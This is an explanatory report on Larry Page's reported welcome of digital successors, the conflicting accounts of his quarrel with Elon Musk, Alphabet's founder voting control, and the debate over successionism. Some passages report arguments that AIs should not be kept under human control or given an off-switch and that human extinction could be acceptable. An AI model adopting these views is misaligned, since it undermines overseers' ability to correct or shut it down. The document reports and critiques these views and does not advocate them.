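# Larry Page's views on digital successors and Google's AI safety conduct

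## Who controls Google's AI work?

Larry Page founded Google with Sergey Brin in 1998. By several accounts, he would welcome digital successors, meaning artificial minds, or a civilisation of them, that replace humanity as the leading form of life. Some people say Brin is similarly comfortable with the idea. The question is whether these views show in Google's AI work, or whether money and competition explain its choices just as well.

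Google's founders, Page and Brin, are no longer executive officers of the company, so their opinions can shape it only through whatever other power they still have there.

### The people and the companies

Page was Google's first chief executive and took the job again in 2011. For most of the same years, Brin was president of the company or head of its technology. Sundar Pichai joined in 2004, ran products such as the Chrome browser and the Android phone system, and is now chief executive of Google and its parent company, Alphabet.

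The other three, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, founded the London research lab DeepMind in 2010. Hassabis shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for work on predicting the shapes of proteins. Legg is a machine-learning researcher who did much to spread the term AGI and later became the lab's chief AGI scientist. Suleyman ran the lab's applied projects, moved to Google in 2019, left in 2022 and has worked at Microsoft since 2024.

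Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that matches people across most intellectual work. It has no agreed test, so claims about its arrival are hard to check. DeepMind aimed to build AGI from the start, and Hassabis told staff in August 2026 that he felt it was "close at hand", as quoted in Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*.

Google bought DeepMind in 2014, on terms that included a board to review the safety of DeepMind's work. Google already had its own AI research group in California, Google Brain. In 2023 it merged the two into Google DeepMind, which is now its main AI unit. Google DeepMind builds Gemini, the family of general-purpose models behind Google's chatbot and many of its other products.

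Google's parent company, Alphabet, describes itself as a collection of companies, of which Google is the largest (Alphabet, 2026). For accounting purposes, it splits Google into Google Services (search, advertising, YouTube and so on) and Google Cloud, and puts everything else under "Other Bets". Some AI research belongs to none of these because Alphabet has centralised it, according to *ITEM 1. BUSINESS*, the opening part of its annual report. Pichai heads both Google and Alphabet, so the chain of command over Gemini ends with him.

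### How two people hold most of the votes

A super-voting share carries more votes than an ordinary share but doesn't entitle its owner to more of the profits. Suppose a company has 100 shares. Outside investors own 90 of them, with one vote each, and the founders own 10, with ten votes each. The founders then have 100 of the 190 votes, or 52.6%, with only 10% of the shares. If the company issues 80 new shares with no votes, the founders' equity falls to 5.6%, but they still have 52.6% of the votes.

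Alphabet's real numbers are surprisingly close to that. It has three classes of share, and their sizes on 6 April 2026 appear in *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), a data vendor's analysis of the official filings:

| Class | Shares (millions) | Votes per share | Part of all shares | Part of all votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, traded | 5,824 | 1 | 48.1% | 41.1% |
| B, not traded | 836 | 10 | 6.9% | 58.9% |
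| C, traded | 5,456 | 0 | 45.0% | 0% |

Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026) lists Page as owning 389 million Class B shares and Brin 359 million. Each Class B share carries ten votes, so Page has 27.4% of the 14.18 billion votes in existence and Brin has 25.3%. Together they hold a majority of 52.7%, but if they disagreed, the other shareholders would decide between them. At Meta, by contrast, one founder can outvote everybody else, as Gioino (2026) describes in *Zuckerberg owns 13% of Meta but controls 61% of its votes*.

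The founders' share of Alphabet's equity has to be estimated, because the ownership table in the proxy statement leaves out the non-voting Class C shares. Brin had about 360 million of those in February 2026, according to financialreports.eu's *Alphabet Inc. — Director's Dealing 2026* (2026), a copy of a regulatory filing. That gives him roughly 5.9% of the equity, though he holds a quarter of the votes. Page probably also has about as many Class C shares as Class B shares, since both men received their Class C shares through the same stock dividend in 2014. On that assumption, the two own around 12% of the company. *Google's Co-Founder Is Cashing Out Another $148 Million* (Ehsan, 2026) puts Alphabet's value at about $3.6 trillion in November 2026, which makes their combined stake worth more than $400 billion.

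The creation of the Class C shares is also an early example of the founders using their voting power. The pension plan of NorthStar Asset Management, an investment firm that campaigns against Alphabet's share structure, argues that other shareholders voted against creating the class and that it passed because of the insiders' ten-vote shares. Alphabet now pays its employees in Class C stock, which slightly dilutes the founders' financial ownership without reducing their control.

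New Class A shares slowly dilute the founders' votes. Alphabet's quarterly report, *Form 10-Q* (2026), lists 5,868 million Class A shares in mid-July 2026. If the founders' holdings had not changed since April, their joint share of the votes had fallen from 52.7% to about 52.6%. Alphabet would have had to issue nearly 780 million new Class A shares after April to bring them below half of the votes, and it sold 12 million in the third quarter. Page's family trusts sell stock regularly, but the amounts are tiny next to his holding. As Ehsan points out, the trusts follow a schedule fixed in 2020, so the sales are weak evidence of what Page thinks of the company today.

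Alphabet's board argues that the founders' locked-in voting majority shields managers from short-term pressure and lets them make large investments that take years to pay off, with AI as its main example. Tian (2026), in *SpaceX's supervoting shares put a decades-old governance debate back in play*, grants that Alphabet's founders used their votes to fund decade-long bets that worked, but adds that the same arrangement has entrenched failure at many other companies. Page and Brin, acting together, cannot claim that investors forced their decisions, because investors cannot outvote them. Profit may still have been their motive, since a stake of that size is a strong reason to care about the share price, but they were free to set it aside.

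That freedom does not extend very far down the company. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left in 2026 after 27 years there to start a research company. Nolan (2026) reports in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* that Dean said being outside a public company would leave his team room for decisions that were not in its purest financial interest. He evidently felt a commercial constraint at Google that the founders' votes had not removed.

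### Who has run what

Most of these dates come from the directors' biographies in the proxy statement.

- **September 1998 to July 2001:** Page is chief executive of Google, and Brin is president and chairman.
- **2001 to April 2011:** Eric Schmidt, a manager hired from outside, is chief executive. Page runs products and Brin runs technology.
- **April 2011:** Page becomes chief executive again. Google buys DeepMind during this period, in 2014.
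- **October 2015:** Google reorganises itself under a new parent company, Alphabet. Page becomes chief executive of Alphabet and Brin its president, while Pichai becomes chief executive of Google.
- **December 2019:** Page and Brin give up their executive posts, and Pichai becomes chief executive of Alphabet as well. Both founders keep their board seats and their votes.
- **April 2023:** Google merges Google Brain and DeepMind into Google DeepMind, with Hassabis as chief executive.
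- **August 2026:** Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then Google DeepMind's chief technology officer, takes over the running of the unit and reports to Pichai. Hassabis becomes its chairman.

### Deciding, vetoing and influencing

Page controls Google in one sense but not in another, and people arguing about his responsibility often confuse the two. Separating the power to decide, the power to veto and informal influence helps avoid this.

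The power to decide comes with an office and lets its holder take actions such as buying a company, releasing a model or signing a contract on their own authority. Page had this power at Google from 2011 to 2015 and at Alphabet until the end of 2019. Pichai has it now, and Kavukcuoglu has it for the day-to-day development of Gemini.

Pichai in turn answers to Alphabet's board, which appoints the executive officers and can dismiss them. Page, Brin and Pichai hold three of the ten seats, and the other seven directors count as independent under stock-exchange rules, so the founders cannot win a board vote by themselves. The board met eight times in 2025, and according to Alphabet every director attended at least three quarters of the meetings, which means Page attended at least six.

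Alphabet's shareholders elect all ten directors every year. Under the company's *Corporate Governance Guidelines*, a director needs a majority of the voting power present at the meeting, and shareholders can also remove directors without cause. If Page and Brin voted all their shares at the June 2026 meeting, they cast about 60% of the votes on each ordinary item. Together they could replace the board, and a new board could replace Pichai. This gives them real power over Google's AI work, but using it would be drastic and would require both of them.

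A veto is the power to stop something without being able to start it. The founders jointly have one over whatever requires a shareholder vote, such as selling Alphabet or changing its share structure. The clearest recent example is a proposal, put to the June 2026 meeting by NorthStar's pension plan and an allied investor, to move to one vote per share. It got 31.1%. The estimate in *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* is that it would have got 95.9% without the Class B shares. Alphabet does not publish results by class, so the estimate rests on an assumption that every Class B share voted with the board, but the gap is too wide for that to matter much. (Even a win would not have bound anyone, since the proposal was worded as a request to the board.)

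Three AI proposals on the same ballot, however, would have failed even under one share, one vote. One would have written oversight of AI into the charter of the board's Audit Committee. It got 3.7% of the vote, and would have got an estimated 11.5% without the Class B shares. The other two asked for reports on AI-generated misinformation and on the data Alphabet uses to train its models, and by the same estimate they would have reached 28.6% and 37.6%. Too few outside investors supported these measures for the founders' super-voting shares to affect the outcome.

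Shareholders don't vote on whether Google should release a model or sell one to an army, so the founders have no formal veto over such decisions. They may have something close to one, because a chief executive who knows the two of them could eventually have him removed has a reason not to do what they both strongly oppose. It is very hard to tell from outside how often this has mattered.

This overlaps with informal influence, which requires no votes or title. It can come from giving advice, phoning, turning up at the office, or being the person whose wishes everyone tries to guess. Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman had a good deal of it in their dealings with Google, since they could threaten to leave and take researchers with them. For Page and Brin, the public evidence is thin and mixed. Alphabet's board wrote in 2026 that they "continue to deeply oversee the company's strategy", but it was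 arguing against equal voting rights and had a strong reason to play up their contribution. The board's Executive Committee for high-level strategic matters, made up of Page as chair, Brin and Pichai, held no meetings in 2025. Page and Brin may leave strategy to Pichai, or the three may not need formal meetings after working together for two decades. The filings are consistent with either explanation, so any claim that Page or Brin influenced a particular choice has to rest on testimony from people who were there, or on emails and similar documents.

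Page's formal authority over Google's AI work changed over time. He was Google's chief executive when it bought DeepMind in 2014, so the purchase fell under his authority. From October 2015 to December 2019, Pichai ran Google and answered to Page, who ran its parent company, and either of them could have been responsible for a decision made in that period. When Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons in February 2025, Page had held no executive post for more than five years, so a case for his involvement would have to show that he influenced the decision.

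## What have Larry Page and Sergey Brin said about machines replacing humans?

Most of what the public knows about Page's view of digital successors comes from other people's accounts of his arguments with Elon Musk. Musk runs Tesla and SpaceX, helped found the AI lab OpenAI in 2015, and in 2023 started xAI, which competes with OpenAI and Google. He and Page were close friends for years, and in their best-known argument Page called him a "speciesist".

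Speciesism means giving a being's interests more or less weight because of its species. Animal advocates popularized the word in the 1970s, and Page apparently extended it to digital minds. Someone who gives a digital mind's interests the same weight as a human's still has every reason to object to killing humans. Successionism, the view that replacement of humans by digital successors would be good or at least acceptable, needs a further claim, such as that the successors would live better lives or that nothing important would disappear with humanity. Judging whether Page held this view therefore requires knowing what else he said and who heard him.

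### An eyewitness account

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, heard the argument and described it in *Life 3.0*, a popular book about the future of AI (Tegmark 2017). He says it took place on 18 July 2015, at a party that Musk and his then wife, Talulah Riley, gave in California's Napa Valley. Page was still Google's chief executive. Tegmark had known Page since 2008, and they had dinner together that evening with their wives. They discussed whether machines would necessarily be conscious, a question Page considered a red herring. Page and Musk then argued about AI into the early hours while a growing circle of guests listened.

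According to Tegmark, Page held that digital life is the "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. Page argued, roughly, that life ought to spread through the galaxy and beyond, and that it can only do so in digital form. (Tegmark explains elsewhere that someone might think so because no biological creature can live for a million years or cross space without a spacecraft.) Page also argued that if people let digital minds be free, instead of trying to stop or enslave them, the outcome is almost certain to be good. He therefore worried mainly that people's fear of AI might delay the digital future or lead to a military takeover of AI, which would go against Google's old slogan, "Don't be evil".

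Page's argument depends mostly on his confidence that free digital minds would turn out well. Musk kept asking why Page was so sure that digital life wouldn't destroy everything people care about. Tegmark records no answer, only that Page at times accused Musk of treating some life forms as inferior because they were made of silicon rather than carbon. That accusation doesn't answer Musk's question, because a being can deserve full moral consideration and still be very dangerous, as many humans are.

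Page never calls human extinction acceptable in Tegmark's account, and "almost certain to be good" could well mean good for humans too. But a "next step" in evolution suggests that digital minds would take over as the leading form of life. Someone who finds that desirable is a mild successionist, even if he expects humans to live on comfortably.

The remark about consciousness is harder to interpret. Many people would welcome digital successors only if those successors were conscious, because otherwise nobody would be around to enjoy the future they built. Tegmark doesn't explain whether Page thought consciousness didn't matter or assumed that advanced machines would have it.

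Tegmark is not a neutral source, because in 2014 he co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which promotes research on AI safety. Musk attended the institute's first big conference in January 2015 and gave the institute $10 million that month. Tegmark's book also sorts thinkers into camps and uses Page as the main example of a "digital utopian". That label is Tegmark's own, and he may have simplified Page's remarks to fit it. He paraphrases Page throughout, except for the word "specieist" (Tegmark's spelling).

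Even so, Tegmark is a good witness. He calls Page thoughtful and friendly, and his defence of the position eloquent, so he doesn't seem to have had a grudge. He wrote well before Musk founded xAI or sued OpenAI, when less money depended on the story. The position was also already familiar. Tegmark names the roboticist Hans Moravec, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the computer scientist Richard Sutton as fellow supporters, so nobody would have had to invent it to make Page look bad.

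Tegmark took Page to be stating a settled view rather than playing devil's advocate, and calls him "the most influential exponent" of digital utopianism. Page may still have overstated his view, since he was speaking late at night after cocktails.

### What journalists added in 2023

*Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), a *New York Times* report, describes what is clearly the same party. It was a three-day celebration of Musk's 44th birthday at a Napa Valley resort, with only family and friends invited. The reporters were not guests, so they relied on other people's memories from eight years earlier.

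In their version, Page said that humans would eventually merge with intelligent machines. He predicted that many kinds of intelligence would one day compete for resources, and the best would win. Musk replied that if that happened, humanity was doomed.

Neither idea appears in Tegmark's passage, so the reporters probably spoke to another guest, though Tegmark may have told them more than he put in his book. The two ideas also have somewhat different implications. If humans merge with machines, replacement becomes a matter of degree, and many people would see the result as a continuation of humanity. A competition that the best intelligence wins is harsher, because humans could lose it. Metz and colleagues also report that Page insisted people should pursue this utopia, which suggests he welcomed the result as well as predicting it.

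Walter Isaacson gave another version in his September 2023 biography of Musk, which he wrote with Musk's cooperation after following him around for two years. According to the summary in Fox Business' *'I f----ing like humanity, dude'*, Musk argued that AI systems might replace humans entirely unless people built in safeguards. Page asked why it would matter if machines became smarter than humans. Musk called human consciousness a precious flicker of light in the universe, Page called him a "specist", and Musk replied that yes, he was pro-human.

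This account of the exchange gives Musk all the persuasive lines, as one would expect if he was the source. It also makes Page sound more indifferent to humanity's fate than Tegmark's account does. But Page's question is about machines surpassing humans, while Musk was worried about machines replacing them, and a person can be relaxed about the first and still object to the second.

### How Musk's story has changed

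The earliest published version portrays Page fairly favorably. In his biography of Musk, published in May 2015, two months before the Napa party, the journalist Ashlee Vance reported Musk's fear that Page might be building something that would end mankind. According to Vance, Musk thought that Page meant well but was too ready to assume that machines would keep doing what people wanted. Thier (2023), in *How Elon Musk lost a friend over AI*, stresses the word "naively" in retelling this. On this description, Page expected humans to stay in charge, so he was not a successionist.

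In April 2023 Musk told the television host Tucker Carlson that Page wanted digital superintelligence, a sort of "digital god", as soon as possible. He said it was "at least my perception" that Page wasn't taking safety seriously enough. According to Futurism's *And, um, then he called me a speciesist*, Musk also told Carlson about the "speciesist" insult, then promoted TruthGPT, a chatbot he was planning. The following month he told CNBC that Page had been "quite cavalier" about the dangers of AI.

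The harshest version comes from Musk's sworn testimony. Musk sued OpenAI and its leaders in 2024, alleging that they had betrayed its founding purpose as a non-profit, and on 28 April 2026 he was the first witness at the trial in Oakland, California. Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections* (2026) has the fullest quotation. Musk testified that he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page said this "would be fine so long as artificial intelligence survives". He said that when he called this insane, Page called him a speciesist, and he told the court that this insult was "the reason OpenAI exists". Courthouse News' *Musk takes the stand in AI war against Altman* reports that he spoke in a monotone for much of his testimony but was most animated on this subject.

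Musk told the story again on 1 December 2026, in the first episode of an interview series from *Tablet* magazine. In the excerpts translated into Chinese in Huxiu's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), he recalls that he used to stay at Page's house once or twice a month and that they had discussed AI dozens of times, perhaps hundreds. He said the turning point came at his birthday party in Napa, when he told Page they had to make sure that humans, and not only machine consciousness, would still exist in the future. Page called him a speciesist for favouring humans, and Musk asked which side Page was on. Musk concluded that the man in charge of Google did not seem to care whether humanity survived.

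The translated excerpts don't mention extinction being "fine". They present Page's indifference as Musk's impression, whereas in court Musk had quoted Page as stating it outright.

### Did the quarrel happen in 2013 or 2015?

The accounts disagree about when and where Page used the word.

| Account | Date given | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Tegmark | 18 July 2015 | Musk's party in Napa Valley |
| Metz and colleagues | July 2015 | Musk's birthday party in Napa Valley |
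| Isaacson's biography | 2013 | Musk's birthday party |
| Musk, April 2026 | 2015 | Page's home |
| Musk, December 2026 | none | Musk's birthday party in Napa Valley |

The courtroom entry combines two press reports. *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) gives the year, and The Ringer (2026) places the scene at Page's home. Journalists noticed as soon as the *Times* report appeared that its date differed from Isaacson's. IBTimes UK's *Larry Page Accused Elon Musk Of Being A 'Specieist'*, for example, mentions both dates without choosing between them.

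The 2015 date is much better supported. Tegmark was there, wrote about it within two years, and gives an exact day. That day was a Saturday, which fits a three-day party. The *Times* reporters also placed it in that month. Only Isaacson gives 2013, and he wrote a decade later with Musk as his main source.

He may have misdated the Napa quarrel, or there may have been two quarrels. Two are plausible, since Musk says he and Page discussed AI at least dozens of times, and Tegmark reports that Page made the accusation more than once in a single night. Page could easily have said "speciesist" in 2013 and again in 2015. But Isaacson's scene and the Napa one both include a birthday party, a heated argument and the same insult, so a wrong date is the simpler explanation.

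This does little to weaken the claim that Page made the argument, because the best evidence for it is Tegmark's account, which has no problem with dates. But the conflict is a good reason not to treat Isaacson's dialogue as a transcript.

The date of the quarrel matters more for judging what Page believed when Google bought DeepMind at the start of 2014. In Isaacson's account, Musk hears soon after the party that Google wants DeepMind, and he urges Demis Hassabis not to sell because "the future of AI should not be controlled by Larry". If the quarrel took place in July 2015, about eighteen months after the purchase, it can't have prompted that warning. In that case Musk must already have been worried, as Vance's book suggests he was. But as far as Vance recorded, Musk's worry then was that Page was careless, and there is no reliable account of Page defending digital successors before 2015.

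Page's behaviour also suggests that there was no serious break in 2013. He praised Musk warmly in public in March 2014, and he joked to Vance about Musk emailing to ask whether he could stay the night. By Musk's account, the friendship finally ended because OpenAI recruited Ilya Sutskever, one of Google's leading AI researchers, in 2015. Musk told Isaacson that Page "felt betrayed" and refused to see him any more. The quarrel about speciesism may therefore explain only why Musk gave up on Page.

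### How far Musk can be trusted

Musk had a lot to gain from the courtroom version. Roytburg reports that he was seeking more than $150 billion in damages on the grounds that OpenAI's leaders had turned a charity into a business. The Page story explains why Musk wanted OpenAI to be a charity, as the opposite of Google, which was closed and run for profit. His company xAI also competes with Google. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, told jurors that the lawsuit came from "sour grapes" after Musk lost a struggle for control of the lab.

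Musk did not do very well as a witness. Ars Technica's *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial* (2026) lists concessions that Savitt got from him despite his own lawyer's objections. According to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026), Musk argued that the only way to stop AI from "killing us all" was to keep it away from people who wanted to make money from it, and later acknowledged that xAI is a for-profit company. The judge called it "ironic" that he was building a company in a field he considered so dangerous.

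On 18 May 2026 the jury took less than two hours to find for OpenAI. KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reports that OpenAI's lawyers had argued that Musk knew about the plans for a for-profit arm and sued too late. This defence didn't depend on what Page had said in 2015, so the verdict is not evidence about Page. Musk's oath also adds little support to the anecdote. Lying under oath is a crime, but OpenAI had no need to disprove the anecdote, so Musk ran little risk of anyone testing it.

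In Musk's favour, he was telling the story in 2023, before he sued, and was still telling it in December 2026, after he had lost, so the lawsuit can't fully explain it. The core of the story, that Musk spoke up for humans and Page called him a speciesist, has also stayed the same, and Tegmark confirms it.

No one has confirmed the remark about extinction. If the exchange took place at Page's home, he and Musk may have been alone. If it took place at the party, many guests could have heard it, including Tegmark, who doesn't report it. He had just founded an institute to help prevent human extinction and would be unlikely to have overlooked such a remark. Page may have said it out of Tegmark's hearing, or Musk may have come over the years to remember "it will probably be fine" as "extinction would be fine". People tend to remember old arguments as starker than they were, without being dishonest.

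Musk's expectations have moved closer to those he attributes to Page. In October 2026 he told Isaacson on a podcast that humans could not realistically stay in control of machines vastly more intelligent than themselves, and that such machines might treat people roughly as people treat chimpanzees in a nature reserve, according to Huxiu's *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026). Fraga's *Musk admite que Larry Page pode estar certo sobre explorar a galáxia* (2026) reports that he also said that month that Page might be right about exploring the galaxy with self-replicating probes. Musk still wants humanity to survive, and hopes that superintelligent machines will look after it. But if both men expect digital minds to overtake humans by a huge margin, they disagree mostly about how much it would matter if humans then disappeared. Musk is the only source for Page's answer to that question.

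### What Page has said in public

Page's recorded remarks on AI are much milder. In an interview in 2000, he said that "artificial intelligence would be the ultimate version of Google". He meant a search engine that would understand everything on the web and give people exactly what they wanted, not a successor to humans.

He went further in a February 2007 lecture to the American Association for the Advancement of Science, saying that some people at Google were trying to build AI on a large scale and that it was not as far off as most people thought. He estimated that human DNA is about 600 megabytes when compressed, smaller than a computer's operating system. He reasoned that if so little code is enough to build a brain, the brain's basic algorithms are probably not very complicated, and the amount of computation matters most.

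Tegmark makes a related point in *Life 3.0*, with slightly different numbers. DNA holds about a gigabyte, while the connections in an adult's brain store around 100 terabytes of knowledge and skills, so nearly all of that must come from learning. Both men describe a short program that learns a great deal on very powerful hardware. Anyone who thinks of minds this way will find it easy to believe that digital minds are possible, but that doesn't imply digital minds should replace humans.

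Page also talked about machines replacing people at work, telling the *Financial Times* in October 2014 that computers would do more and more jobs and that nobody could wish this away. Many economists who would oppose the end of humanity agree with that, so the remark is weak evidence of successionism.

In March 2014, the broadcaster Charlie Rose interviewed Page at a TED conference. Google had just agreed to buy DeepMind, and Page spoke enthusiastically about its program that taught itself to play video games. He also said he would rather give his money to Musk than to charity. As Thier quotes him, Musk "wants to go to Mars, to back up humanity", and "that's a worthy goal". This is the remark that fits worst with Musk's testimony, because someone indifferent to human extinction would have little reason to care about a backup.

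This is limited evidence, because Page was praising a friend in front of an audience. He may also have thought that a human colony on Mars and a galaxy full of digital minds were both good goals. Still, these are Page's own words, and they favour the gentler reading of his remarks in Napa, in which digital minds take the lead without humanity having to die out.

Page has neither confirmed nor denied the reports in public. Futurism asked Google about Musk's claims in 2023, and the news story *At his OpenAI trial, Musk relitigates an old friendship* notes that Page had still not commented by the time of the trial. His silence is very weak evidence either way, because he has given hardly any interviews on any subject in the past decade, though one could argue that he would have corrected a false report that he was unconcerned about human extinction.

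### Sergey Brin

None of these accounts describes Brin as taking part in the quarrel or attributes any view of digital successors to him. He comes up in Musk's testimony only because, as Dawn reports, he and Page repeatedly tried to persuade Sutskever to stay at Google.

In 2004 Brin told *Newsweek* that people would be better off with all the world's information attached directly to their brains, or with an artificial brain smarter than their own. In 2014, on stage with Page and the investor Vinod Khosla, he said people should presume that machines would one day reason and think better than humans can. The first remark is about improving humans, and the second is a forecast. He didn't suggest on either occasion that machines should replace humans.

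Brin's most considered public statement is the founders' letter for 2017, which Alphabet published in April 2018. He described the revival of AI as the most significant development in computing in his lifetime. He then raised worries about its effect on jobs, whether anyone can understand what the systems are doing, fairness, the manipulation of people, and safety. His safety worries included both science-fiction fears about sentient machines and practical matters such as testing self-driving cars. He ended by calling for responsibility, care and humility.

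Brin's letter to shareholders is conventional technological optimism with conventional caveats. A founder wouldn't announce in such a letter that machines should replace humans, so it can't rule out that Brin thinks so in private. His more recent memos to Gemini staff don't settle the question either, because they are about working hours and winning the race to AGI.

The claim that Brin is comfortable with human replacement therefore rests on his association with Page. He founded Google with Page, controls it jointly with him and shares his excitement about AI. These ties may make Brin somewhat more likely than a random technology executive to agree with Page about digital successors, but friends and business partners often disagree, even about much smaller questions.

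### Grading the evidence

There is good evidence that Page defended digital successors in 2015. A named eyewitness published an early, detailed account that was not hostile to him, and the *Times* report and Musk's retellings agree with its main points. Page very likely called digital life a desirable next step, thought that the outcome would be good if digital minds were free, and called Musk a speciesist for worrying about humans in particular.

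The evidence that Page would accept human extinction is poor. It comes from one man, who gave his account more than ten years after the event, while he was involved in a lawsuit and competing with Google. Page's remark about backing up humanity is slight evidence against the claim.

It is also unclear when Page held these views. There are signs that he was relaxed about AI risk before Google bought DeepMind, but the first solid report of anything like successionism dates from July 2015. There is no comparable report from later years, and he may have changed his mind since.

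For Brin there is no direct evidence at all, and his view is best treated as unknown.

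## What would such a view lead an AI company to do?

Even if Page still believes what Tegmark heard him argue in 2015, it isn't obvious what he would want Google to do. That depends on which of several beliefs matters most to him, and reports tend not to distinguish them. *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), an AI Frontiers essay about the moral views of AI developers, describes Page as arguing that AIs should replace humans. A *Wall Street Journal* essay, excerpted at length in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, describes him as wanting to "let the best minds win". The *Journal* essay cites Tegmark's book, but Tegmark's account of the party contains neither claim in that form.

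### Welcoming successors, merging, and equal weight

A person could hold any one of these three views without the other two: that digital successors would be welcome, that humans will merge with machines, and that humans deserve no special moral weight.

Émile Torres, a philosopher who has long criticised Silicon Valley's plans for the far future, distinguishes wanting digital successors from wanting to merge with machines. In *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, Torres (2026) writes that people who welcome successors want to build new minds that displace humans, like an invasive species on an island. People who want to merge hope to become digital themselves, either by enhancing their bodies or by uploading, which means copying the workings of a brain into a computer. One of Torres's examples of the second group is Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who has argued that people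 can survive superintelligence only by merging with machines. Altman also signed up to have his brain preserved for uploading, but he doesn't appear to want separate machines to take over.

The belief that humans deserve no special weight is a purely ethical position, not a forecast, and a person can hold it without welcoming humanity's replacement. Some people welcome successors for reasons unrelated to fairness. Accelerationists, for example, want as much intelligence in the universe as possible and see humans as a stage toward that goal.

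People can also expect digital minds to take over without welcoming it. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes someone who builds AI at a big lab and sees no alternative to rule by a (hopefully benevolent) AI, but who says this is "not my preferred outcome". Musk's forecast has changed less than his attitude to it. In 2014, Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man* recounts, he hoped that humanity was not just a "biological boot loader" (a boot loader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main one). In October 2026, in a post quoted in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026), he called spreading superintelligence to the stars "a great success condition" for such a bootloader.

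Page seems to have partly held each belief. Tegmark heard him welcome digital life and object to speciesism, while Metz and colleagues report that he predicted a merger.

### The case for digital successors

The argument starts from the idea that experiences matter regardless of what material produces them. If a computer program could feel joy exactly as a person does, its joy would be worth as much. Digital minds might also live for millions of years, travel between stars and feel things no human can. A universe full of them could then contain far more of what makes human life worth living. Anyone who still preferred a human universe would have to explain why humans are special, and favoring them because they are one's own species sounds uncomfortably like favoring one's own race.

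Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, made this case at a New York symposium in September 2025. *The people who want AI to replace humanity* (Samuel, 2026) reports that Faggella compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that currently carries it. If AI could carry the flame much further, he asked, shouldn't people let it?

Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award, prefers to compare AIs to children. He asked the *Journal*'s writer whether a parent would want a button that turns a child off for doing the wrong thing. He also said he saw nothing "sacred about human DNA", and that human extinction would be OK if humans were holding the universe back. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* describes a talk in which he argued that treating powerful AIs as slaves would be unethical. That is a serious argument if AIs come to have interests, since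 people have often been wrong about whose interests count, usually in their own favour.

But none of this shows that humans should disappear. The philosophers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom have discussed "super-beneficiaries", digital minds that would get far more wellbeing than humans from the same resources. According to AI Frontiers, they consider a compromise in which such minds get 99.99% of all resources and humans keep 0.01%. Eliminating humanity would then free up hardly any resources, so even someone who cares only about total wellbeing has little reason to want it. The essay replies that nobody can steer the future so precisely. Developers may one day have to choose between guaranteeing human survival and keeping open the chance of a vast digital civilisation, and some might risk human survival. How worrying successionism is depends a lot on how likely developers are to face such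 a choice.

### Two replies

The blogger Scott Alexander (2024), in *Should The Future Be Human?*, accepts much of the argument but doubts that the successors would be any good. He says he could accept a galaxy of robots with their own art, politics and philosophy, but not a single unconscious machine that turns everything into paperclips, and he expects the default outcome to fall in between. Consciousness might accompany only a few of the ways to process information usefully. A society of AIs might work more like a hive mind than a nation of individuals. Music may be an accident of how human brains work, in which case a mind built for one goal might have no use for it.

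He is also sceptical of merging. People have never merged with their swords, cars or laptops. For about ten years after a machine defeated Garry Kasparov at chess, teams of humans and computers could beat computers alone, but now the human adds nothing. This is a good argument against merging to stay competitive, though some people might still want to merge for other reasons, such as living longer.

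Alexander answers the speciesism charge with a thought experiment about an advanced alien fleet coming to kill everyone and take the Earth. He bets that even Page would want humans to fight back. Calling this prejudice would be strange, because people have a right to life however sophisticated their attackers are. This is an argument against a violent takeover but not a peaceful one, and Alexander says he would be most willing to accept replacement by AIs that didn't force it on anyone.

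In *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, Torres (2025) rejects the whole project of digital succession, even if the successors flourish. Torres calls it antihumanist and compares it to twentieth-century eugenics. Eugenicists wanted some groups of humans to dominate the others, and Torres says technologists now want a new species to dominate all humans. Torres also argues that people could not survive by uploading their minds, because an uploaded mind is a program that anyone can duplicate. If one copy died and the other lived, you would be both dead and alive, which makes no sense, so neither copy could be you.

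Torres also argues that humans and their digital superiors wouldn't coexist for long, since humans would be useless to them and would use up resources. This assumes that the digital beings would keep others around only if they were useful, but most people care about their grandparents whether or not they are useful. Still, there is no guarantee that digital beings would be kinder than Torres assumes, and in Napa Musk kept questioning Page's confidence that they would be.

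### What each belief predicts

The table compares what a company would do if its leaders acted on one of these beliefs with what it would do if they only wanted to make money.

| | Successors are welcome | Humans will merge with machines | Humans get no special weight | Profit alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on control of AI | Low if any successor will do, high if only a good one will | High, at least until merging is possible | Depends on whether AIs have interests | Enough to satisfy customers and regulators |
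| Outside veto | Resist, if people who fear AI would hold it | Accept, if it makes AI safer | No clear prediction | Resist |
| Speed of release | Fast, if delay seems costly | Fast, if safe | No clear prediction | Fast when rivals threaten, slower when a release could hurt the existing business |
| Military use | Page's version opposes military control | No clear prediction | No clear prediction | Accept, if the gains exceed the cost in staff and reputation |

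Control here means being able to monitor, correct and shut down an AI system. Sutton's comparison with children suggests spending little on it, and Samuel reports that successionists think it wrong even to align AIs with human values. But anyone who cares about Faggella's flame has a strong reason to do safety work, because a carelessly built successor might feel nothing, and humanity would then have died out without leaving a conscious successor. Alexander points out that making a successor to be proud of takes the same kind of work as making one that people could trust with humanity's fate. A thoughtful successionist might therefore fund a lot of safety research but object to plans to keep AIs under human control forever.

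Page reportedly thought that free digital minds were almost certain to turn out well, and someone that confident will see less need for safety research. This is due more to the confidence than to any fondness for digital minds, since a person who cared only about humans but was equally sure that machines would treat them well would spend just as little on it. A small safety budget is therefore weak evidence of successionism.

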